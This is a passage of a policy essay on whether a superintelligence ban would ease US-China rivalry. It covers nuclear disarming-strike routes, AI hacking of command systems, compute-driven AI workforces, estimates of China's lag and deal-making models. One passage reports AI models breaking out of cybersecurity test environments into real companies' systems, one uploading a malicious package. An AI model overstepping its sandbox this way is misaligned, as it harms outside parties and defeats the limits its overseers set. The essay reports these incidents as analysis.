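Human analysts could not look at so many pictures, but image-recognition software can. Winter-Levy calls this a proven use of AI, and it needs nothing close to superintelligence. Rivals would notice thousands of new underwater sensors or a large missile shield, but he adds that they might not notice better image analysis, because the attacker would only be processing data it already collected.

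The defender's countermeasures are mostly cheap. It can cover roads with netting, drive faster, dig tunnels, and move at night or under cloud, although radar satellites work in both conditions. A country that hides 100 launchers among 400 convincing decoys forces the attacker to hit 500 targets, and in a war it could also shoot at the satellites. Fetter and Sankaran note that the same technologies can protect nuclear forces, because large groups of small satellites make communications and early warning harder to destroy. A tired or careless government might still be attacked before its launchers leave their garages, since countries disperse them mainly at times of high alert.

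### Shooting down the survivors

With missile defences, an attacker can try to intercept whatever is launched by the missile forces its first strike missed. In the earlier example, the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers. If every surviving launcher fires one warhead and defences stop 90% of warheads, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 37% to 90%. If every missile carries ten warheads, as the largest Soviet ones did, the chance is only about 52%.

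No country has a shield nearly that good against a large attack. Defenders have less than 30 minutes to detect and track missiles flying at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell real warheads from decoys and hit them. Winter-Levy cited an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the best case that AI could change this. Pimpale thinks disarming strikes have always been possible in principle but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. He expects AI to do most of the thinking in aerospace engineering, and estimates that a country with an AI lead could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. It could then afford radar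 satellites to track submarines and trucks, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

A tenfold cut looks optimistic on Pimpale's own figures. At the two American rocket companies whose accounts he examined, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% to 22%. Even if AI did all of that for free, 31% to 51% of the cost would remain, so rockets would become two to three times cheaper. To reach a tenfold cut, AI would also have to reduce the cost of manufacturing and materials by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale argues that AI could do some of the work included in that cost, such as quality engineering, and could make some components cheaper because their price mainly reflects research and testing. But in his example, a tenfold cut would only bring an interceptor down to the price of a missile, and he assumes that the rival's costs do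 not fall. If both countries' costs fell by the same proportion, the interceptor would still cost ten times as much as the missile.

A country facing missile defences can also build weapons that bypass them. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defence can stop, partly because the United States left the ABM Treaty and improved its defences. Pimpale's scenario requires capable AI engineers but not superintelligence. Of all the routes, it depends most on how far one country leads the other.

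### Attacking the chain of command

A cyberattack comes closest to the extreme case in which all the weapons fail together, because it might disable many at once. Winter-Levy considered cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command systems, and also the most uncertain. The American nuclear command, control and communications system is made up of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. An intruder might disable early warning or delay a launch order long enough for missiles to arrive.

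Recent tests show that current AI is already good at some of the skills involved. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures. Such signatures matter to militaries because they let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halved its key strength and took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs to find. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

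Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no real messages. But the model found a serious flaw that human reviewers had missed, and any government could afford many such searches.

AI models have also broken into working systems by mistake. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave them internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta's and Google's models also entered companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model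 from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

The victims' systems were reachable from the internet, whereas governments keep nuclear command networks largely separate from it and can isolate them further. According to Winter-Levy, governments also rely on several backup networks that run different software, so a single flaw is less likely to disable them all. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system designed to retaliate automatically if its leaders were killed.

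An intruder would also have to stay inside these networks undetected for a long time, and could not test its software on them. Any disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons before communications recovered. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike may become feasible, but doubts that anyone could hack launch-on-warning systems outright. He expects AI to be more useful for confusing or delaying them. Defenders will also have AI, and nobody knows which side it will help more.

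Hacking is the route to defeating a nuclear power on which current AI systems have advanced furthest. A ban on superintelligence would do little to close that route, because it would still allow a system that was superhuman only at hacking.

### Drones and faster targeting

An army could also try to win with conventional weapons before its rival decided to use nuclear ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could attack command centres, and perhaps nuclear weapons themselves, too fast for the defender to respond. Having large numbers of these weapons would make this easier. They would need to navigate and coordinate well, but they would not need to outperform people at anything else.

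The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how far AI has already sped up targeting. Palantir's AI-enabled system, Maven, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. It reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) and other press reports, citing American officials, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

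Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war provides little direct evidence about deterrence. It does show that speed doesn't guarantee accuracy. A bombing campaign can succeed even if some of its information is months old, but a disarming strike could fail because one launcher has moved since it was last photographed.

Faster targeting could matter in a war over Taiwan, for example by helping China disable American bases and ships in the first hours. James Fearon, whose arms-race model appeared earlier, accepts this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. But he argues that such gains would not let anyone conquer a nuclear power. War between states without nuclear weapons resembles a wrestling match, which the stronger side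 usually wins, while war between nuclear states resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can therefore outbid the stronger one. The United States and South Korea have a combined economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they have very little power to make it do anything important.

Fearon also guesses that better targeting will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground. If he is right, AI allowed under a ban could still help a country win a small war or take a disputed island, but it could not settle the whole rivalry. The two governments would still have plenty to compete over, but the ban would have removed the biggest reason to compete, as its supporters hope.

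### Time to adapt

Fearon means his argument to cover everything from current AI to superintelligence. He thinks a disarming strike involves so many untestable steps that no computer could give an attacker confidence in it, and that only something like mind control would change this. Edward Geist of RAND goes further, arguing in a 2023 book that combining all the sensor data may be computationally intractable. On their view, superintelligence would give less of an advantage than the governments racing for it believe, and a ban would calm the competition mainly by correcting that belief.

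Leaders' mistaken beliefs about AI may be harder to correct than weaknesses in their weapons. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do, regardless of what it can do. Miles Brundage warns there that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought its deterrent was about to fail. Winter-Levy said that even if deterrence survives, preserving it could be dangerous. Countries might give junior officers launch authority or drive their missile trucks faster, and both would make accidents more likely.

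Winter-Levy argues that the outcome depends on whether AI produces military advantage faster than the threatened country adapts. If it does, a first strike looks more promising for a time than it did before. The US Navy seems to have had a partial opportunity of this kind between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

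Military habits usually reduce the first of these speeds. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb it, and compared the forces to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Slow adoption can hurt the defender too, as the Columbia submarines show. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on surviving whatever AI brings instead of on winning the race. They want it to make its systems more resilient and prepare counters to enemy AI.

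A ceiling that held would help the defender by ruling out a leap from human-level to vastly superhuman AI within months, the case that most worries people who otherwise trust deterrence. But AI below the ceiling could still bring sudden change. Pruet and colleagues describe thresholds at which a small gain in capability flips the balance between deterrence and attack. In planning, for example, a side that can look only slightly further ahead than its rival may be able to set traps the rival cannot see. Pruet and colleagues also describe "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas and ordinary elsewhere, and give cybersecurity as a current example.

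A ceiling's effect on these routes depends on where the line is. The Statement on Superintelligence would leave all of them open, including AI that sped up military science tenfold. A line at automated AI research would probably slow the arrival of better AI hackers and engineers, but the two countries could still use the AI they already had to design interceptors. The near-freeze that Scher and colleagues propose would do the most to block Pimpale's scenario, which needs AI engineers considerably better than today's. But software that recognises trucks in photographs or submarines in sonar recordings can be small enough to train below the proposal's lowest threshold, and the satellites that supply the pictures would remain legal.

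Pimpale suggests that a treaty could directly cap satellite constellations, interceptors or the computing power that armed forces use for research. He doubts that the leading country would sign such a treaty, since only the country behind would gain.

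## Would computing power and industry decide the contest instead?

If a ceiling held and neither country could disarm the other, the rivalry would depend on how much each could do with AI of roughly equal quality. The stronger country would be the one that ran more copies, ran them more cheaply, or connected them to more factories and weapons.

### More copies of the same model

A trained model is a file, and its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. The number of copies working at once is

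N = C/c

where C is the compute available for running models and c is the compute each copy needs. A country with ten times as much compute can therefore run ten times as many copies of the same model. Without a ceiling, it might use the extra compute to train a better model. At the ceiling it could not, so most of the extra compute would go into a larger workforce.

That workforce could be very large. Jason Li of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million copies of a frontier model at once (Epoch AI, *Economic impact of AI*). The higher figure is about the size of the American labour force. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion copies for cheaper models, so an owner who accepts lower quality could have roughly twelve times as many workers.

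Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. With equally good models, it could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces. If China spent half its compute on research and one American programme matched that amount, the United States could run 17 times as many AI workers as China (8.5 units of compute to 0.5, counting China's total as one unit). If three American laboratories each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 15.

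A country can also run more copies by reducing c. Chan testified to Congress that some Chinese laboratories' models activate only part of the network for each piece of text, while others use less compute to relate distant parts of a long document. If a Chinese copy needed half as much compute as an American one, the nine-to-one lead would shrink to 4.5 to one. But Astral Codex Ten argues that Chinese models are no more efficient than American ones, and that most advances in one country soon reach the other.

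### When numbers replace quality

If one copy of a model has a 1% chance of finding a flaw in a piece of software, and copies search independently, ten copies together have about a 10% chance of finding it and ninety have about a 60% chance. But if the model cannot find the flaw at all, ninety copies do no better than ten. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their searches would not be fully independent. Somebody still has to recognise the right answer when a copy produces it.

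Numbers help most when a job divides into many separate pieces, such as checking code, sorting satellite photographs or answering customers. They help less with research, where one result often determines what to try next. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, but that its research is only about 1.9 times as fast as a result. That is close to the square root of 3.5, and by the same rule a ninefold advantage would make research about three times as fast.

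Phil Trammell, also of Epoch AI, argued in July 2026 that even millions of automated researchers might be limited by how well people or machines can divide, coordinate and recombine their work. If he is right, a country with a much larger AI workforce would do far more routine work than its rival but might not invent much faster.

But a ceiling would make a large AI workforce a safer investment. Today a better model can quickly make many weaker ones obsolete, which gives a country with fewer chips some hope of leaping ahead. Once both countries had the best legal model, the follower would have to catch up by getting more chips, using them more efficiently, or putting its copies of the model to better use.

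### The same capability gets cheaper

Even if a ban held AI capability fixed, power would still shift, because the cost of a given capability falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

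Suppose a government's budget pays for a million copies of the most capable model the ban allows. If the cost per copy fell thirteenfold each year, the same budget would pay for 13 million copies after one year and 169 million after two. Each copy would be no more capable than before, so testing the model would not reveal the increase.

Those figures are probably too high for a ceiling that lasts. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Under a ceiling, the best legal level would keep getting older, so its cost would fall ever more slowly. Roodman and Bye also suggest that AI companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition drives the price down. That makes AI cheaper to buy but does not let a chip run more copies. Readers of the article raised other objections,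 including that investors subsidise today's prices and that checking an AI's work costs money.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a smaller fall of five- to tenfold a year. It cites another study that found a yearly fall of about threefold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another. Even a threefold yearly fall would multiply a workforce by nine in two years.

According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its compute grew 2.6 times. Better hardware contributed a good deal to this growth. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data, and both have improved along with the chips' arithmetic performance. A treaty that counted only arithmetic operations would miss much of the growth.

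The terms of a ceiling would determine how much cheaper AI models could become. Under the Statement on Superintelligence, companies could keep making permitted models cheaper. The near-freeze that Scher and colleagues propose would slow these cost reductions by banning many of the experiments that produce them. If each country kept its share of the world's chips, cheaper copies would make both AI workforces far larger without changing the ratio between them.

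### Where the two countries stand

In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November 2026, Dan Wang estimates that the United States leads China in compute by roughly seven to one, slightly below Parrack's estimate, and in models by six to nine months. American investment in AI computing has doubled as a share of GDP, reaching 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

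Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). They expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

China's own chip production will not close that gap soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the chips' performance. They estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls restrict the equipment and components it needs most.

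Chinese companies have partly made up the difference with American chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, about five times what the Horinger centre can supply to its AI machines. Part of the evidence is that China records importing 75 times more server equipment from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records sending there. Taiwan records the country a server is first shipped to, while China records the country where it was made, so the gap suggests that servers are reaching China through other countries. Some are ordinary servers that anybody may sell to China, but Nanos and colleagues argue that the high average price means many contain AI chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China.

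China's position in electricity is much stronger. It generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. A data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses about 9 terawatt-hours, so a hundred of them would need less than a tenth of China's supply. China is still adding capacity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a floating platform 70 kilometres off the southern coast with two wind turbines as tall as a 73-storey building.

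Plentiful electricity lets China use less efficient chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which would use more energy and be harder to connect. A country with spare power can run that many chips, but only if it can make or buy them. For now, chips limit China's AI workforce far more than power does.

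China's lead is greatest in machines that an AI could operate. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in the United States. That ratio of nearly nine to one is about the same as Parrack's ratio for the American lead in compute. If a country's strength were its computing power multiplied by its robots, the two leads would almost cancel out. The real relationship is surely more complicated, since most of these robots do repetitive work without advanced AI. Still, an American lead in digital workers would not automatically become a lead in physical production.

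The American bank JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting on frontier capability. A ceiling would limit that directly, while China's drive for adoption could continue. In August 2025, China's State Council set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027. A target is weak evidence of actual use, though, and Americans are adopting AI too. In an August 2026 survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos, one in five American workers said AI now did work they had once given to another person.

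Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post by a signatory of the Statement, argues that businesses are years away from making full use of what current models can already do. If so, adoption could matter more than compute for some time. A country that used a third of its AI capacity well would get more from it than a rival that had twice the capacity but used only a tenth.

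### From growth to dominance

An AI workforce could eventually make one economy much larger than the other. Suppose the two start out equal, and AI lets one grow at 10% a year while the other grows at 5%. After ten years their relative size is (1.10/1.05)¹⁰, so the first is about 1.6 times as large as the second. Faster growth would widen the gap much sooner:

| Faster economy | Slower economy | Relative size after ten years | Years until ten times as large |
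|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1.6 | About 50 |
| 20% | 5% | 3.8 | 17 |
| 30% | 5% | 8.5 | 11 |

China's economy grew about 10% a year for three decades after 1978, so the first row has a precedent, but no large country has sustained 20% growth for a decade. AI workers could design a factory quickly, but people or machines would still have to mine the materials and build it.

At market exchange rates, the American economy is about one and a half times the size of China's. If the United States grew at 10% a year and China at 5%, the American economy would be about two and a half times the size of China's after ten years. If the rates were reversed, China would roughly draw level.

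Military strength would change even more slowly, because armed forces use weapons they bought years ago. Suppose two equal countries have both been growing at 5%, spend the same share of their income on weapons and keep each weapon for 20 years. If one country's growth then rises to 10%, after a decade its economy is 1.6 times as large as the other's, but its stock of weapons is only about 1.2 times as large. The rival could match the higher spending by raising its military budget from 2% of its income to 3.2%. If the other economy were ten times as large, the rival would have to spend 20%, which few countries have done outside a major war.

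Economic advantage therefore starts to look like military dominance when the weaker country can no longer afford to match the stronger one. The stronger country's economy would probably have to be several times larger, for long enough to replace old equipment. The Soviet Union kept up with the United States for decades on a much smaller economy by spending a larger share of it on arms. A nuclear arsenal makes dominance even harder to achieve, as North Korea's independence from far richer enemies suggests.

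Rivals would also notice much of this construction early. Power stations, chip factories and large data centres take years to build and are visible from space. The images of Horinger showed that villages had been demolished to make room for it. But a breakthrough in training methods could fit in a single file, and a rival might learn of it only when the resulting system was already in use.

The economic contest could move faster than an ordinary one and be harder to see. Better software lets a data centre run more copies of an AI without any change to the building, so satellite images could show the number of chips but not the number of copies. A government could also move a million copies from customer service to hacking overnight, while turning a car factory into a drone factory would take months. A lead in compute may therefore turn into military strength faster than a lead in steel would,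 at least for work that needs no new machines.

### Chips as the prize

On a calmer reading, governments can live with slow, visible competition. A country that fell behind would have fewer AI workers than it wanted, but it would have years to respond.

The debate over export controls offers some support for this. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (February 2026) argues that the case for the strictest controls depends on superintelligence being close. If a delay of a few years would let American companies reach it first and gain a permanent advantage, a blockade might be justified. Otherwise, it says, controls would mainly cut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and help Chinese producers replace them. The commentary wrongly assumed that AI progress had levelled off, but its reasoning would apply if a ban that both sides trusted put superintelligence out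 of reach.

The opposite reading is that Washington would have a strong reason to keep its chip controls even if nobody could build superintelligence. With the quality of models fixed, chips would become one of the main things separating the two countries, and denying them to a rival is cheaper than building more. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If China gains one more, the American lead falls from 9:1 to 4.5:1. To restore it by building, the United States would have to add nine units, so by this measure each chip kept out of China would be worth nine new American ones.

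Beijing would have as strong a reason to get round them, since smuggling in one unit would double its workforce. So a ceiling could calm frontier research while making both governments compete harder over factories, shipping routes and data centres.

Strategists already describe compute this way. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which America defends its compute advantage and one in which Chinese companies catch up because America does not. In the first, Washington tightens export controls and speeds up AI adoption. Both policies would still serve a purpose under a ban on superintelligence.

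The fight over chips has intensified this autumn even with no ceiling in place. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported that American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response and that the administration was divided over foreign chip sales. The Commerce Department issued its new chip export rule on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. By early December, Nanos and colleagues write, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had paused loans for related projects. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

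The leaders still met, which suggests that they can manage a hard fight over chips. But the fight could become more dangerous, because Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that Beijing might act against the island if it believed American companies were close to AGI using chips made there. A ban on superintelligence would make that fear less urgent, but if a ceiling on capability made the amount of computing power decisive, Taiwan's factories would matter even more to both countries.

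A ban seems more likely to harden competition over chips than to ease it, since it would remove one motive for controlling them but strengthen another. That would not necessarily make the whole rivalry more dangerous, because falling behind in chips is gradual and a government can try to reverse it, while losing a race to superintelligence might be sudden and permanent.

Negotiators could also set a separate limit on compute, much as the London treaty extended the naval limits to cruisers. Continuations proposes that the United States and China cap how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, because large data centres are visible from space and give off a lot of heat. But American chips do more work per watt than Chinese ones, so equal gigawatts would allow the United States more AI workers. A cap on new building would also preserve the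 existing American lead, so Beijing would presumably ask for a larger allowance to offset both advantages.

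## Would the follower catch up, and would the leader allow it?

A cap on new data centres would preserve the American lead, but a ceiling on capability would tend to erase it. The country in front reaches the line first and has to stop there while the other keeps going. Suppose American companies reach the line in January 2028, and Chinese companies are seven months behind and continue at their old pace:

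| | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | At the line | Seven months short | Seven months |
| April 2028 | At the line | Four months short | Four months |
| August 2028 | At the line | At the line | None |

The lead lasts longer if the follower slows down too. If the lead is L months and the follower moves at a fraction s of its old speed, it catches up after L/s months, so at half speed the seven-month lead would last fourteen months. The lead also lasts longer if the ceiling rises. If the ceiling rose at a quarter of the old pace and the follower kept moving at full speed, it would catch up after about nine months.

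A rule that stopped both countries on the same day, however far each had got, would instead preserve the lead. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the plan's opening freeze would do this, but both countries would later raise the ceiling at the same rate.

### How far behind is China?

Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago American models could do what the best Chinese model does now. How long China will take to reach America's current level matters more for a ceiling. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimates both for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. By the first measure, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. By the second, Chinese companies seemed likely to need almost nine months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released that April. The second figure is larger because Mythos Preview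 was a big step up from earlier American models.

These estimates use item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's capability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Researchers fit these numbers to the results of many models on many tests, which puts all the models on one scale. They can then see when an American model first reached the score a Chinese model has now.

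The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used this method on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) found that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, the newer GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks at the difficulty where DeepSeek's model solves half.

DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months, but DeepSeek chose which tests to report. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some of them were not public. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and points out that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's show a widening one.

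The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compares the best closed models with those whose weights anyone can download, which include most leading Chinese models. It finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The gap is probably smaller on public tests in part because developers can train for questions they have seen.

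Other reports give the gap as a percentage. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3% in October. But if the best score on a test rises by 4% a year, a 3% gap still amounts to a nine-month lead.

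Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. July headlines about Kimi K3 suggested that this had changed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the lead American policymakers counted on might be gone.

Kimi K3 did less well in government tests of its hacking. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It did not take full control of the target software in any of 41 tests, while the best models did so in about 20.

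China narrowed this gap within weeks. In September, five months after Mythos Preview appeared, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the same model six to seven months behind in hacking overall. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to nine months.

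Seven months therefore still seems a reasonable rough estimate. But nearly all these estimates are based on release dates, and American companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its release, and scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back stronger models when Kimi K3 came out.

### Copying, theft and publication

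Some of China's speed comes from following the leader. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that federal investigators found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to harvest the outputs of American models.

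Nobody outside these companies knows how much this helped. scaling01 found that since about the autumn of 2025, leading Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on a popular index, despite having less compute. Distillation might explain the faster improvement, but so might training for well-known tests, or the advantage of knowing which methods work.

China could close the gap almost at once by stealing a trained model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that American companies are far from able to keep out a determined government, so a race to superhuman AI might end with China getting it right after the United States does. Publication also helps China catch up legally. Chinese developers already use algorithms discovered in America, and Plan A would require companies to publish all the algorithms they discover.

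If the leader slows down, the follower slows too, because it has less new work to borrow from. The AI Futures Project puts the raw American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. At the six-month midpoint, this implies that China would advance at about half its present speed. The project also suggests that an American slowdown, combined with a rapid effort to improve security, could even give the United States a larger lead later.

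Once American companies reached the ceiling, how quickly Chinese companies caught up would depend on whether the American companies sold access to their best legal models. If they did, Chinese companies could keep learning from those models until they reached the ceiling too. If they kept the models to themselves, catching up would take longer, but the American companies would give up most of the revenue from them.

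### What would each government accept?

Plan A argues that China would agree to a deal partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that this is why Washington would refuse. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up are the concessions most likely to attract Beijing and the hardest for an American president to defend. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Inspections could show whether each side was complying, but they could not make either side want the deal.

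Suppose being ahead is worth 100 to each country and being behind is worth 0. Without a deal, Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of staying ahead, while Beijing expects to catch up and puts the American chance at 50%. If a deal guaranteed a tie, worth 50 to each, Washington would give up 30 and Beijing, by its own estimate, would give up nothing. If the deal instead gave the United States 80 and China 20, Beijing would give up 30. At 65 to 35, each would give up 15, so a deal is possible if both think avoiding the dangers of a race is worth at least 15.

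Friedman is probably right that shared danger alone does not settle this, but the danger can still be large enough to justify the concessions. An uneven split is also possible when both countries face the same ceiling, as long as the United States keeps its lead in chips.

That makes export controls central to any bargain. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) supports talks with China on AI safety, but only while "holding the line on export controls". Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Beijing would therefore be negotiating over safety with a government that was also trying to keep China behind in AI.

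In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) start from the opposite problem, arguing that China will never accept a deal on the pace of AI that keeps it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Throttling presumably means slowing China's AI progress from outside, for instance by cutting off more chips. The subtitle, "Trade Throttling for Pacing", suggests that Washington would give up the threat in return for Chinese restraint. Amodei, by contrast, would keep the controls in place during the talks.

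In the example above, such a threat could help by making Beijing less optimistic. If Beijing thought it had only a 30% chance of getting ahead, it would accept 35. But if the threat also made Washington more confident, Washington would ask for more. The threat makes a deal easier only if it brings the two governments' expectations closer. It could also backfire by convincing Beijing that it needs its own chips more than it needs an agreement.

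Another objection to any tie is that the leader could not regain its lead. This would be a serious problem if AI research had become so automated that a small head start kept growing. AI Futures Project is less worried about a domestic slowdown, because the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Under a mutual ceiling, however, speeding up would break the agreement, and the United States would start from the same place as China. It would still have more compute, which is another reason for Washington to refuse to give up its chips in negotiations.

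### Paying the follower in knowledge

A leader could also offer the follower something in return for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a deal in which the leader offers technology.

Two states build up knowledge of ordinary AI, and one starts a few discoveries ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1 and may produce a discovery. Any discovery by the leading state may be transformative AI, which ends the race, but nobody knows how many discoveries that will take. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. At the end of each period, the leading state may share some of its knowledge.

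Each discovery produces an income of α in every later period. The two states split the income from discoveries they both have, and the leader keeps all the income from discoveries only it has. The state that reaches transformative AI first gains τ in every later period, and the other loses κ.

Under the deal, the follower stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to competing permanently. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the follower gets a growing stock of technology for free, and both suffer fewer accidents.

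Paying the laggard money to stop its research often fails. The leader would keep advancing until the laggard was too far behind to threaten a race, and could then stop paying. Knowing this, the laggard would resume its research shortly before that point. The leader would expect this and stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning carries back to the beginning, so they never make the deal. If the leader shares knowledge instead, the laggard stays close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

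Payment does work under some assumptions. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off.

Even then, the gap may have to be a particular size for neither side to prefer racing. In one example, a period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. The payoffs are 0.9 a period for an ordinary discovery, 1 for winning and −4 for losing. If the laggard is one discovery behind, it prefers to race because it could easily overtake. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race because it will probably win anyway. Both sides prefer not to race only when the gap is two discoveries.

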